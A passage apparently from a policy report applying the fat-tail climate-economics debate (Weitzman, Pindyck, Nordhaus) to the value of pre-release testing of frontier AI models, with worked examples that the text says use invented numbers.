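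A distribution has a fat tail if the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as they become more extreme. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that such tails are hard to avoid. Analysts have to estimate from limited data how widely outcomes vary, and because they are unsure of that estimate, they must assign extreme outcomes a higher probability. In standard economic models, an extra dollar is worth more to people who have less, and its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Because that value rises faster than the probability of such low consumption falls, the expected benefit of protection is infinite, a result Weitzman called the dismal theorem.

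To get a finite answer, he set a minimum level of consumption that depends on how much society values its own survival. If that value is 1,000 times annual consumption, society would give up 83% of its consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life. If it is 100 times annual consumption, roughly the usual figure for one person's life, the same formula gives 33%.

Pindyck (2010) replied in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* that the value of an extra dollar must have a limit, and that a thin tail can then justify more spending than a fat one. He compared two distributions of global warming, both with about a 10% chance of warming above 4.5°C. The table applies his formulas with the value of extra consumption capped at three temperatures. An extra unit of consumption is worth 1 if there is no warming.

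| Temperature at which the value stops rising | Expected value, thin tail | Expected value, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| No limit | 13 | Infinite |

Pindyck is right that the thin tail justifies more protection when the cap is 6°C. But Weitzman had already pointed out that with a cap, the answer still depends on a number nobody knows. The last column shows this, since the thin-tailed result levels off at 13 while the fat-tailed result keeps rising with the cap.

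Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected that the infinite result requires either a very fat tail or extreme aversion to risk. He also pointed out that the theorem contains no policy choice. If no policy can prevent the worst outcomes, they shouldn't affect which policy to choose. The value of a release test should therefore include extreme harms only to the extent that withholding the model would prevent them. For example, the risk of an enormous catastrophe caused by stolen model weights doesn't make the test more valuable, because withholding the model wouldn't prevent the theft.

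*Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Weitzman, 2013) calls the infinite result "absurd" but keeps it as a warning against ignoring extreme losses just because their probabilities are unknown. Weitzman's 2009 paper lists "runaway computer systems" among the other possible catastrophes that might need this kind of analysis. He worried less about large asteroids because data on orbits and past impacts constrain estimates of their probability. No comparable data exist for catastrophes caused by frontier AI.

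### When larger stakes make a test worthless

The earlier formulas show that a test is worth more when the possible harm is larger, but only up to a point. The table changes only the harm and keeps the invented 1% prior, $1 billion holding cost and error rates. The last column shows how sensitive a test with a 5% false-positive rate must be to have any value. The figures are this report's own arithmetic, not published results.

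| Harm | Best choice without a test | Value of perfect information | Value of the invented test | Sensitivity needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | Release | $390 million | $184.5 million | 12.7% |
| $100 billion | Either | $990 million | $544.5 million | 5% |
| $200 billion | Hold | $990 million | $144.5 million | 52.7% |
| $1 trillion | Hold | $990 million | $0 | 90.6% |
| $10 trillion | Hold | $990 million | $0 | 99.1% |

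If the harm is $1 trillion, releasing the model has an expected loss of $10 billion. Holding it costs $1 billion, so the regulator should hold it. A clean result lowers the probability of danger to 0.42%, but the expected loss from release is still $4.2 billion, so the regulator should still hold the model. An alarm only strengthens the case for holding. The test is worth nothing because neither result changes the decision.

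Anyone who proposes testing as the answer to catastrophic risk therefore has to show that the test is good enough to justify a release. At $1 trillion, evaluators would have to catch 31 out of 31 known dangerous models to be 95% confident that the sensitivity exceeded 90.6%, and nobody has 31 such models to test. Combining tests could help. If an alarm from any one test put the release on hold, three versions of the invented test with independent errors would have a combined sensitivity of 93.6% and be worth about $209 million. The combination would do worse if the tests tended to miss the same dangerous models.

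Dismissing the test because it misses 40% of dangerous models would be just as wrong. If the harm were $1 trillion but the prior only 0.1%, the same test would be worth about $549 million, three times its value in the original case.

The test's value of zero also depends on being able to make any model safe for $1 billion without knowing what is wrong with it, which is hard to believe for a trillion-dollar danger. If the only alternative to release were abandoning the model at a cost of $25 billion, a regulator with a 1% prior would release it by default, and the test would be worth $4.6 billion. People who agree that the stakes are enormous may therefore disagree about testing because they disagree about the cost of doing without the model.

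### Results that serve more than one release

A test result may also help people who aren't deciding whether to release that model. Evaluators can use it to improve later tests, defenders can prepare for an attack, and officials can revise the mandate. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of these benefits for AI tests, so the examples here again use invented numbers.

If testers learned something from one evaluation that raised the sensitivity of the next ten tests by two percentage points each, the lesson would be worth $78 million. But an analyst who valued those tests at a sensitivity of 60% may have already counted the lesson. The $78 million is an additional benefit only if the analyst valued them at 58%.

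Warnings to defenders can also lead an analyst to count a benefit twice. In the earlier example where an equally dangerous foreign model arrives after six months, holding the American model prevents only a quarter of the harm, and the test is worth $4.5 million. If the evaluators also warned defenders, who then prevented a third of the remaining harm, half the harm would be prevented in total and the test would be worth $64.5 million, ignoring the defenders' costs. If the analyst had already assumed that the hold prevented all the harm, the warning would add no benefit. The analyst can avoid double counting by estimating the total losses from all models with the mandate and without it, then subtracting one total from the other.

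Evidence for later rules could be worth more than either. Suppose a 30-day mandate costs $103 million per model, and its benefit over voluntary testing is equally likely to be $20 million or $136 million. A permanent mandate would lose an average of $25 million per model, and a trial on ten models would lose an average of $250 million. But if the trial revealed the true benefit, and officials kept the mandate for the next 40 models only if the benefit was $136 million, there would be a 50% chance of gaining $1.32 billion. Including its losses, the trial would therefore be worth $410 million on average.

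Ten releases would probably not be enough to show the benefit, because if each model has a 1% chance of being dangerous, there is a 90% chance that none of the ten is. Evaluators would have to learn from reference models with known dangers, and some of that work could be done without a mandate. An agency could count the $410 million only if the trial was needed to get the evidence and the law let officials end the mandate afterwards.
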